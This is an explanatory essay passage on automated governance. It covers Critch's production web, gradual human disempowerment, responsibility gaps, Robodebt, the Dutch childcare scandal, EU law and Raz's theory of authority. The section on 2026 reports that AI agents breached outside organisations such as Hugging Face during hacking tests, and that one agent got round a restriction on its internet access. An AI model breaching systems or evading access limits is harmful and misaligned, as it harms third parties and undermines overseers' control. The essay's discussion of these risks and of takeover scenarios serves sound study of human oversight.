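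Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and governments try to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones, so they relax their rules. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead along the way, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. To keep one person out of the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. Critch concludes that shutting down one company or correcting one program would not stop the production web, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure on all the companies.

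He describes that pressure as a control loop, which makes it a regulator in the cybernetic sense. When a company produces too slowly, it loses customers and investors until it speeds up or closes. Nobody chose this regulator's goal, whereas Ashby assumed that somebody outside the regulator had chosen it.

Critch wrote all three versions of the story, so their shared ending is not evidence that the ending is likely. Critics have also asked where the harm comes from. A fully automated company whose programs served its shareholders could compete as hard as any other and still spend its profits as the shareholders wished. The harm in the story occurs only if the programs have other goals or the shareholders ignore damage to everyone else. Critch assumes that training has left the programs with goals that nobody can identify.

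### Complexity or competition?

Lem and Kaczynski mainly describe machines taking over tasks that have become too complex for people. In Moravec's and Critch's accounts, people could still do the work, but more slowly or at a higher cost, so anyone who kept employing them would lose to competitors who used machines. We can distinguish complexity from competition in a particular case by asking what would happen if everyone agreed not to use the machine.

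If Europe's grid operators agreed to give up automated control, the lights would go out more often, because the grid is too complex for people to run by hand and no person can correct its frequency within seconds. If every stock exchange banned high-speed trading programs, people would go back to trading shares more slowly, as they did for centuries. But a single firm can't go back on its own, because faster rivals would take its profits. Competition also explains most of the other cases where a program has replaced clerks, drivers or translators.

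So far, the evidence that people have reached the limit of what they can manage comes only from narrow technical tasks, such as these adjustments to the grid. There is much more evidence that firms automate because of cost and speed. Competition between states seems to drive automation less reliably. Soviet officials blocked OGAS even though their country had good reason to fear falling behind the United States.

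A government can deal with competition by binding all the competitors to the same rule, but no agreement will enable people to do a task that is too complex for them. The government then has to simplify the task or accept worse results. Competition can also create complexity. Once trading firms have replaced their traders with machines to save time, the market runs too fast for any trader, and people can no longer do a task they once did more slowly than the machines.

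### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) combined these ideas into a general account of how people could lose influence over society. In their account, AI replaces people in one role after another, without a sudden advance in technology or a plot by the machines. They think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and possibly in extinction.

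Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer them deliberately through votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts. These institutions also need human labour and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without harming themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook this dependence because nobody has ever seen a large society without it. AI would remove the dependence, which would also weaken the deliberate controls, since a strike achieves little if programs can do the strikers' work.

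In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national income, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then raises output to 400 units but cuts the workers' share to 15 per cent. They still receive 60 units and can buy as much as before, but their spending now guides less than a sixth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the workers' share fell to 5 per cent, they would receive only 20 units and be poorer than before. Even 60 units might not cover basic needs if automated firms drove up the price of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet those needs.

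Firms also have reasons to replace people with programs before the programs are clearly better. A program can be copied at once, while a person needs years of training. Minimum wages and payroll taxes also apply only to people. Students may avoid a profession that they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop training people for it. The profession then becomes short of skilled people, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

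Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Some customs and ideas spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, but that limit no longer applies if programs can create ideas and pass them on. Their example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. A pattern can therefore spread this way, but this one did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such imitation.

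States need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, which gives those people some power over the government. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the East German security forces did not fire on some 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with automated police would not have to worry that they might disobey. If it also drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue and can ignore their populations.

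The comparison supports them only in part. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments court their votes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, and pensioners live in societies that other people run. There is not yet an example of how a state behaves when it needs hardly any of its people.

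### Why one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another for good or ill, so we can't assume that the state will correct the economy or that public opinion will correct the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. Companies that profit from AI can do the same, and the laws they obtain may make them even richer.

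Measures that protect human control in one area can also weaken it in another. If AI replaces most workers, a government can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then rely on the state for their income, and would have to trust it more because it would no longer need their taxes. If the state protects people from manipulative programs by controlling what they see and hear, it gains power over public opinion. More direct democracy would give people more power over the state, but programs that manipulate voters could then influence the state's decisions too.

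Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how far the process has gone, for example by tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major business decisions that programs make. They would also tax AI revenue, require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that bargain for individuals. They expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since every limit reduces profit and so gives firms a reason to evade it. A country that adopted strict limits on its own might fall behind others. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

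Their case rests on historical comparisons and plausible incentives rather than on a measured decline. The process had not visibly begun by one of their own measures, labour's share of income, which had remained stable. That offers limited reassurance, because they also present a simple model in which wages first rise as AI spreads and collapse only shortly before it can do every task. If the model is right, wages could look healthy even when the danger is close, which also makes the theory hard to test while people could still act on the result.

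### How an office loses the way back

Sensible decisions can add up to a result that nobody would have chosen. In a hypothetical benefits office, staff get 10 per cent of claims wrong and a new program gets 8 per cent wrong, so the office hands the claims to the program. Some years later the rules and the population have changed, and the program gets 15 per cent wrong. The director considers returning the claims to staff, but they have not decided one for years and would now get 20 per cent wrong.

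| | Staff errors a year | Program errors a year | Choice with fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 8,000 | Program |
| Some years later | 20,000 | 15,000 | Program |

The office was right to prefer the program both times, given the figures it had. But if the staff had stayed in practice and kept up with the changes, they might still be making only 10,000 errors a year, 5,000 fewer than the program makes now. The program could get almost 20 per cent of claims wrong before the director had a reason to drop it.

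The office can still return the claims to staff if it accepts more errors for a year. Suppose staff get 20 per cent wrong in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent from then on. They would make 5,000 more errors than the program in the first year, as many as the program in the second and 5,000 fewer every year after that. The office would break even after three years. A director whose minister looks only at this year's errors will probably not try.

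The office would have done much better to leave a tenth of the claims with the staff from the start. At the original error rates, this would have caused 200 extra errors a year. Over 25 years, that adds up to 5,000, the number of avoidable errors in a single later year. The office would also have kept people who could train others, and it could have seen from their results when the program became worse than they were. A public office can do this more easily than a firm whose rivals automate every claim.

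Skills can fade faster than in this example. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish medical centres that had introduced an AI aid for examining the bowel. Before the centres used it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28 per cent of patients. Once the aid was in regular use, the rate was about 22 per cent among patients they examined without it. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so the aid may not explain the whole difference.

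### Would people resist?

Critics of gradual disempowerment have asked why people would put up with it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they extend present trends into the future and treat society as a passive observer. He wants authors to name the social mechanisms that would speed the process up, slow it down or split it into several paths.

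One mechanism Jedlička proposes is that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom may act long before it can. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development. By reacting to predictions of disempowerment, people might then prevent it.

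He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict both AI and public debate about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss of influence, which would require all countries to follow the same course. They would answer that countries that hold back on AI become poorer and weaker. Nobody knows how large that disadvantage would be, and it might be small if AI brings its benefits slowly.

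Jedlička's examples of resistance support his argument less than he suggests. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, lost, and he acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Hollywood's screenwriters did win limits on the studios' use of AI in 2023, after striking for almost five months. But they won because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of bargaining power. Such resistance is likely to work best early, while the people resisting are still hard to replace.

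The charge that Kulveit and colleagues overlook opposition is also too strong, since they explain why it might fail and list ways to support it. Jedlička is right that they do not specify the conditions under which opposition would succeed, but he does not specify them either. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that society might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest suddenly broke out.

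### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how soon any of this could happen. They compare AI to electricity. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace and people to stay in control of it. They think more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

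A slow pace would give people time to notice mistakes, but it wouldn't by itself prevent gradual disempowerment, which could also take decades. It matters more whether people can supervise systems that are more capable than they are, and the experiments on oversight give mixed results at best. Narayanan and Kapoor think that machines will outperform trained people by a wide margin at fewer tasks than many expect. For example, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The superforecasters' shrinking lead over language models puts that prediction in doubt.

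Competition may also restrain firms that delegate to machines too early. Uber sold its self-driving car business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company Cruise in 2024, after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along the road. Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept expanding. But customers and investors can react to a car crash because they can see it, and they can't see an office's staff slowly forgetting how to decide claims.

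### Delegation and pauses in 2026

Some of the newest evidence about how quickly people delegate comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic sells the model and used its own models to make the ratings, and the people who supervise the work can still intervene. The figure also does not measure how important the tasks were. Even so, a rise of this size in six months suggests that not every organization needs decades to change how it works.

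Complexity can't be the main reason for this change, because people were doing nearly all of the same research in February. Speed is a more likely reason, since Anthropic competes with several companies that are also automating their research. If its researchers now do less of the work themselves, they may lose practice, as the benefits office's staff did, though six months is too short to tell.

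People at the same companies have also shown that they can pause their work on AI. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organizations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got round a restriction on its internet access.

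Each company paused even though it lost time to its competitors, so competition had not made stopping impossible. However, the pauses were short and came after the harm. About a week after the July attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

The pauses mostly affected models still in development, which few people outside the companies relied on. Kaczynski's claim about suicide concerned systems that already keep a society running, and a company can stop training a new model far more easily than a country can stop using an old one. A government could find out how dependent it has become by having one benefits office decide its claims without the program for a month.

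## Who answers for what a machine decides?

When an official wrongly stops a family's benefits, the family can ask for a reason, complain to a superior and, if the official was careless, blame the official. It is less clear whom they can turn to when a program made the decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, according to which a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". Governments and firms have let computers make such decisions anyway, so philosophers, courts and official inquiries have had to work out who should answer for them.

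### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. A device's operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by stating how the device will behave. The manual can be unwritten, as with candles. A user who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

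Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. One of his examples is a group of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they should learn to wait there, and afterwards they should learn not to. They learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a lift keeps an executive waiting for half an hour and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts have changed their own program since delivery, in ways it could not predict. The building's owner didn't choose the lift's behaviour either. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and he calls such cases a responsibility gap.

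Societies already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, and they spread the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases far more common. He rejects human supervision as a remedy for much the same reason as Lem. If an expert could check every diagnosis made by a cancer-detecting program in a remote clinic, he writes, nobody would need the program. He also thinks we can't do without such machines, because traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs.

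His gap therefore depends partly on the argument from complexity. Where people or fixed, readable programs could do the job well enough, a society could close the gap by using them instead.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias describes only one of four problems. If a program wrongly stops a mother's childcare benefit, she might face any of them:

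- Culpability: nobody deserves blame, because nobody intended the mistake or could have foreseen or prevented it.
- Moral accountability: the official who acted on the program's output can't explain to her, or even to a colleague, why it was reasonable to do so.
- Public accountability: the agency can't justify the decision to a court or parliament, perhaps because a private contractor keeps the software secret.
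- Active responsibility: the people who build and run the program do not see preventing such harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

The remedies differ too. A compensation fund could repay the mother even if nobody was to blame, but she still wouldn't learn what had happened. Software that explains its output might help the official without giving the contractor any reason to prevent the next mistake.

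Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organizations can produce responsibility gaps even without machine learning. In older welfare offices, caseworkers met claimants and had considerable discretion. When a program applies the rules, much of that discretion moves to the programmers who translate the law into code and the analysts who supply the data. Claimants never meet these people, and courts seldom question them.

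### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

People sometimes blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps and made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had no direct reading of a crucial water level and relied on a misleading instrument. Managers had also saved money on maintenance, and regulators had been too inattentive.

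Certification rules can produce the same result. After an Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, investigators examined how its pilots had responded when the autopilot disconnected. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilots the specified time to take over. By that standard, the only part of the system that could have failed was the crew.

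Elish's most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software did not recognize the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a car that hardly ever required her to intervene.

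Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish attributes this partly to investigators having spent months tracing the fault before the public heard of it.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which revives Stafford Beer's ideas, the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which blame can disappear. An organization hands a decision to a rule or procedure. The employee who announces the decision can't change it, and the people who wrote the rule never hear the complaints. In one of his examples, staff of the airline KLM at Amsterdam's airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder in 1999. The animals had arrived without the right papers and the agriculture ministry had ordered their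 destruction, so everyone involved could say they had followed the procedure.

In cybernetic terms, an accountability sink cuts the feedback from a decision's results to the people who could correct it. Accountability sinks can exist without computers, but a program can apply a bad rule to a million people cheaply and without a clerk who might object.

### Responsible for choosing the machine

The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever chooses to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for that choice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, defends this view with the case of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She can't control the car during the seizure, but she is still responsible because she chose to drive knowing the risk. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon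 can't predict whom it will kill, but knows it might kill civilians.

On this account, people are responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, made their own decision and knew the relevant risks or should have known them. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Its size depends on how precisely people must foresee the harm. A benefits agency can foresee that its program will make mistakes, but perhaps not that it will mistreat applicants who have changed their names. If foreseeing "some mistakes" is enough, there will be hardly any harms for which nobody is responsible. The epilepsy case supports this broad reading, since the driver can be responsible without having known when the seizure would come or whom she would hit.

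However, the driver could have taken a bus, while Matthias notes that the maker of the learning lifts may have had no safer design to sell. If the risky machine is the best option, choosing it may be right, and we may owe its victims compensation without having anyone to blame.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard also denies that the gap exists, but he relies less on the choice to use the machine. As John Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Tigard argues that either we can trace the harm to people, who are then responsible, or we can't, in which case it is a mistake to demand a culprit. That would be a good answer after an earthquake, but it is less satisfying when a government installed the machine that caused the harm, because the victims may still want an explanation and a promise that it won't happen again.

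Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients can't avoid wronging somebody, and letting a machine choose might spare the doctor a terrible burden. This argument is hard to extend to government because ministers would often like to be spared such burdens too. Deciding which families should lose support in a budget crisis may be tragic, but voters have good reason to want a person to answer for the decision.

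Another proposal is to treat AI like bridges. A society sets a tolerable rate of failure, and if a bridge collapses even though its builders met the standard, nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas what it means for AI is still disputed.

### When nobody chose the whole arrangement

In many accidents, several people are responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. People can deserve blame even when it is hard to divide it among them.

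Responsibility is harder to assign when each person acted sensibly and the harm comes from their combined choices, as can happen when control passes to machines step by step. Suppose three banks each reject 5 per cent of reliable borrowers by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, only one reliable borrower in 8,000 is turned down by all three. Then each bank adopts the same credit score because it is cheaper and wrongly rejects only 4 per cent. Each bank now makes fewer mistakes, but they all reject the same people. One reliable borrower in 25 can't get a loan from any of the three, although no bank decided to shut these people out.

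Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), would say that all three banks must answer to the borrowers. He argues that people owe an explanation for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. The driver would wrong the parents a second time by dismissing the death as misfortune. Kiener then imagines a car whose software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up, and whose owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. The software's engineer, the car's owner, and any testers and regulators who contributed all owe the victims an explanation. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility.

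But each of the three banks can give the rejected borrower a good reason: the new score makes fewer mistakes than the old method. The borrower still has no loan, and nobody has active responsibility for the combined result, meaning a duty to watch it and the power to change it.

The reply about choosing the machine therefore works best inside an organization, where a director or minister has authority over the whole. In a market, no single adopter has that authority, but a legislature can create it, for example by making a regulator check how many people are rejected by every lender. If legislators know about the problem and do nothing, they are responsible for that choice.

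### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the fortnightly earnings welfare recipients had reported with annual income records from the tax office. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no further evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000, and then lost her job. She correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights and received benefits. The program would divide A$26,000 by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, then count that amount as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

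Officials had previously made about 20,000 checks a year and often asked employers for the actual figures. The automated scheme made about 20,000 a week, and recipients had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from some 381,000 of them. The settlement he approved cancelled or repaid the debts and added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

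A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet left out this advice. From 2017, Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so few other recipients could learn of them.

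Robodebt was an accountability sink. Hundreds of thousands of people received evidence that the method was wrong, but their complaints did not change the decisions of those who could have stopped it. It did not create a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, since the program did not learn and a clerk with a pocket calculator could have checked its results. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, though it could not penalize those who had left. Government lawyers had understood the problem before the scheme began, so the case doesn't show that welfare had become too complex for human understanding.

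### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a learning program. From 2013, the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model that learned from earlier cases to give applications a risk score. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why an application had scored high. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

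The model selected people for checks, but much of the financial ruin came from a public rule. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded back the entire benefit. A family that received €10,000 in benefits and owed €2,000 of its own, but could prove it had paid only €1,900, would have to repay all €10,000. The tax authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

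In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticized ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognized more than 40,000 as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

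An official who couldn't explain why the model had flagged a particular mother faced a gap in moral accountability, but the main failure was institutional, as with Robodebt. People had chosen nationality as an indicator and could have removed it. Without the all-or-nothing rule, a high score would usually have led to an unpleasant check rather than a ruinous debt.

We can't infer from these two cases how often programs do harm in ways that nobody can understand. Inquiries could expose both cases because the decisive rules were simple enough to explain in a report. If nobody could understand how a program did harm, its victims might never learn enough to demand an inquiry.

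### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the person has explicitly agreed to, or national or EU law permits with suitable safeguards. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

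This gives the person someone to turn to, but the article doesn't specify what authority that reviewer must have. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must be able to change the decision. The word "solely" also gives organizations a reason to have an employee sign each decision. If that employee merely approves what the program recommends, the law may have created a moral crumple zone.

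The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and said that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would answer for a score it couldn't explain, and the bureau, which could explain it, would have no duty to. Of the rules discussed here, this one most clearly places responsibility with someone able to exercise it. Unlike a single bank, a bureau that serves many banks can also see the combined effect of its score.

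In February 2025, the same court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a program used their data. The case involved an Austrian woman who had failed a credit check for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The court said that giving her a complicated formula would not have been enough.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many that assess people for public benefits, credit or jobs. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it.

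This division in principle gives the developer and the user each a duty they can fulfil. But experiments suggest that even trained reviewers with authority miss many errors, so an organization could follow the staffing rules and still have weak oversight.

An amendment has also delayed most of the duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

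The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt at all, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The GDPR has no such limit, but it lets a government authorize automated decisions by law. Australia's royal commission recommended rules that would cover even a calculation as simple as Robodebt's division by 26. Agencies would have to say when they automate decisions, explain in plain language how the process works, give people a clear way to seek a review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts.

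## Would people still be free, and how would they see themselves?

The last regulator Lem describes in "Doubts and Antinomies" can only give advice, not orders. But people do worse whenever they refuse its advice, and humanity could eventually turn into "a well-behaved child". Lem ends by asking whether the regulator's weakness would give people any strength.

In this case, nobody uses force, and people suffer only when they ignore good advice. If they still lose some freedom, the loss must come from something other than coercion or bad results.

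The lessons would be harder to learn than Lem suggests. People who reject the machine's advice see the results of their own choice, but not what would have happened had they followed the advice. Suppose a government rejects the machine's budget and unemployment rises to 7 per cent. The machine calculates that its own budget would have kept the rate at 5 per cent, but nobody can observe that. Where similar decisions recur, people can test the advice, for example by having fifty towns follow it and fifty others ignore it. They can't test a country's largest choices this way, so they would have to rely on the machine's own estimate of how badly they had done.

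### A body run from outside

Lem expects machine regulation to change how people feel about their lives even if it works well. People have always ruled or been ruled by other people, so whatever happened in a society came from human action, even when nobody intended it. An economic slump that ruins families, for example, results from what people buy, sell and fear. Lem thinks it would be quite different to know that "electronic minders" had taken charge of our fate.

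Lem compares this to a person who knows that a centre outside him controls his life processes, rather than his brain or the laws of his own body. The centre prescribes the best behaviour for every cell, enzyme and nerve fibre. He might be stronger and healthier, and live longer, than if his body regulated itself. Lem thinks practically everyone would still find the arrangement unnatural.

One objection is that, as Lem himself points out, nature already runs most of our bodies for us. We have no more say over our livers than we would if a distant computer ran them. Some people with type 1 diabetes already wear pumps that measure their blood sugar and adjust their insulin every few minutes, and many describe the pump as a relief. But they chose the pump, it leaves them free to think about other things, and they can take it off, whereas Lem's patient can't disconnect the centre.

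A society also differs from a body because its members, unlike cells, have plans of their own. A machine can keep a liver working without overriding anyone, but to keep an economy steady it has to influence what people do and perhaps what they want.

Lem expects a new mythology in which people credit the machines with greed and other intentions they don't have. People could then fight a useful machine because they think it is hostile, or trust one too much because they think it loves them. Either belief can also distract them from whoever owns the machine and chooses its goals.

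### When it makes sense to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022) offered the best-known account of when people should let someone else's judgement replace their own. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer is that authorities exist to serve the people under them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out three conditions:

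- Normal justification: people act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they try to follow those reasons directly.
- Independence: on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- Knowability: people can form a reliable belief that the authority meets the other two conditions.

In Raz's account, an authority's directive replaces the reasons the authority has already taken into account. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who accepts the board's authority doesn't weigh fun against safety again, because that was the board's job. Advice, by contrast, is one more reason to weigh. Lem's regulator therefore becomes an authority in Raz's sense only when people stop weighing what it tells them, as the well-behaved child has done.

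It can be rational to stop overruling a machine. Suppose a minister gets 70 per cent of a long series of yes-or-no decisions right, a machine gets 90 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the machine will be right in 27 of these. The minister will stay at 70 per cent if she follows her own view whenever they disagree, but reach 90 if she always follows the machine. Overruling it helps only if she can tell which seven cases it got wrong. She is still right in about one disagreement out of five, so it can be rational to obey a machine even if, unlike Lem's, it is sometimes wrong when people disagree with it.

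Lem's regulator meets the condition of normal justification because Lem stipulates that its advice is better. It would also meet some practical requirements that *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) draws from Raz. An authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify those directives without weighing all the reasons again. But a real machine might fail Raz's requirement that directives rest mainly on reasons that apply to the people concerned. A program designed to keep the unemployment figure low may push people into jobs that make them worse off.

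Lem's regulator advises on practically everything, and the independence condition rules out much of what it does. Getting the right dose of a medicine matters more than choosing it oneself, but many people would rather choose their own husband or wife than accept a better match from a program. A society may feel the same about whether to explore space or how equal its incomes should be. On Raz's account, a machine could have authority over the power grid but not over such questions.

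Knowability is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. If Lem is right that controllers can't judge a superior machine's results, people can't reliably know that following it serves them, unless its results are frequent and comparable enough to form a track record. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to tell whether Raz also requires people to actually hold a reliable belief that the conditions are met. If he does, a machine could make excellent decisions and still have no authority over people who had never examined its record.

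Placani doubts that Raz's conditions can establish legitimate authority even for humans. She argues that knowing we do better by following someone gives us a reason to act as if that person had legitimate authority, but not a reason to believe it. There may also be no common scale for comparing the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it oneself. For example, if a machine's budget would create 50,000 more jobs than parliament's, nobody can calculate whether the extra jobs would make up for parliament no longer deciding the budget.

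*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) considers another reason a machine might lack authority, which is that authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, and AI systems arguably lack it. The paper suggests that, on this view, an AI that gives orders is like a small child bossing her older siblings, who may play along but have no duty to obey.

Some philosophers deny that obedience can be justified. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts Raz with Robert Paul Wolff, who claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Wolff thought that people may do what they are told only if they do it because they have judged it right for themselves. He would accept Lem's people listening to the regulator but object once they followed it out of habit.

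### Freedom and unchecked power

If freedom means that nobody interferes with our choices, Lem's people are completely free. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that this definition is incomplete. A slave with a kind master may never suffer interference, but he depends on the master's goodwill and has reason to keep him in a good mood. For Pettit, people are free when nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, whether or not anyone uses it. In later work, he suggests testing for this freedom by asking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

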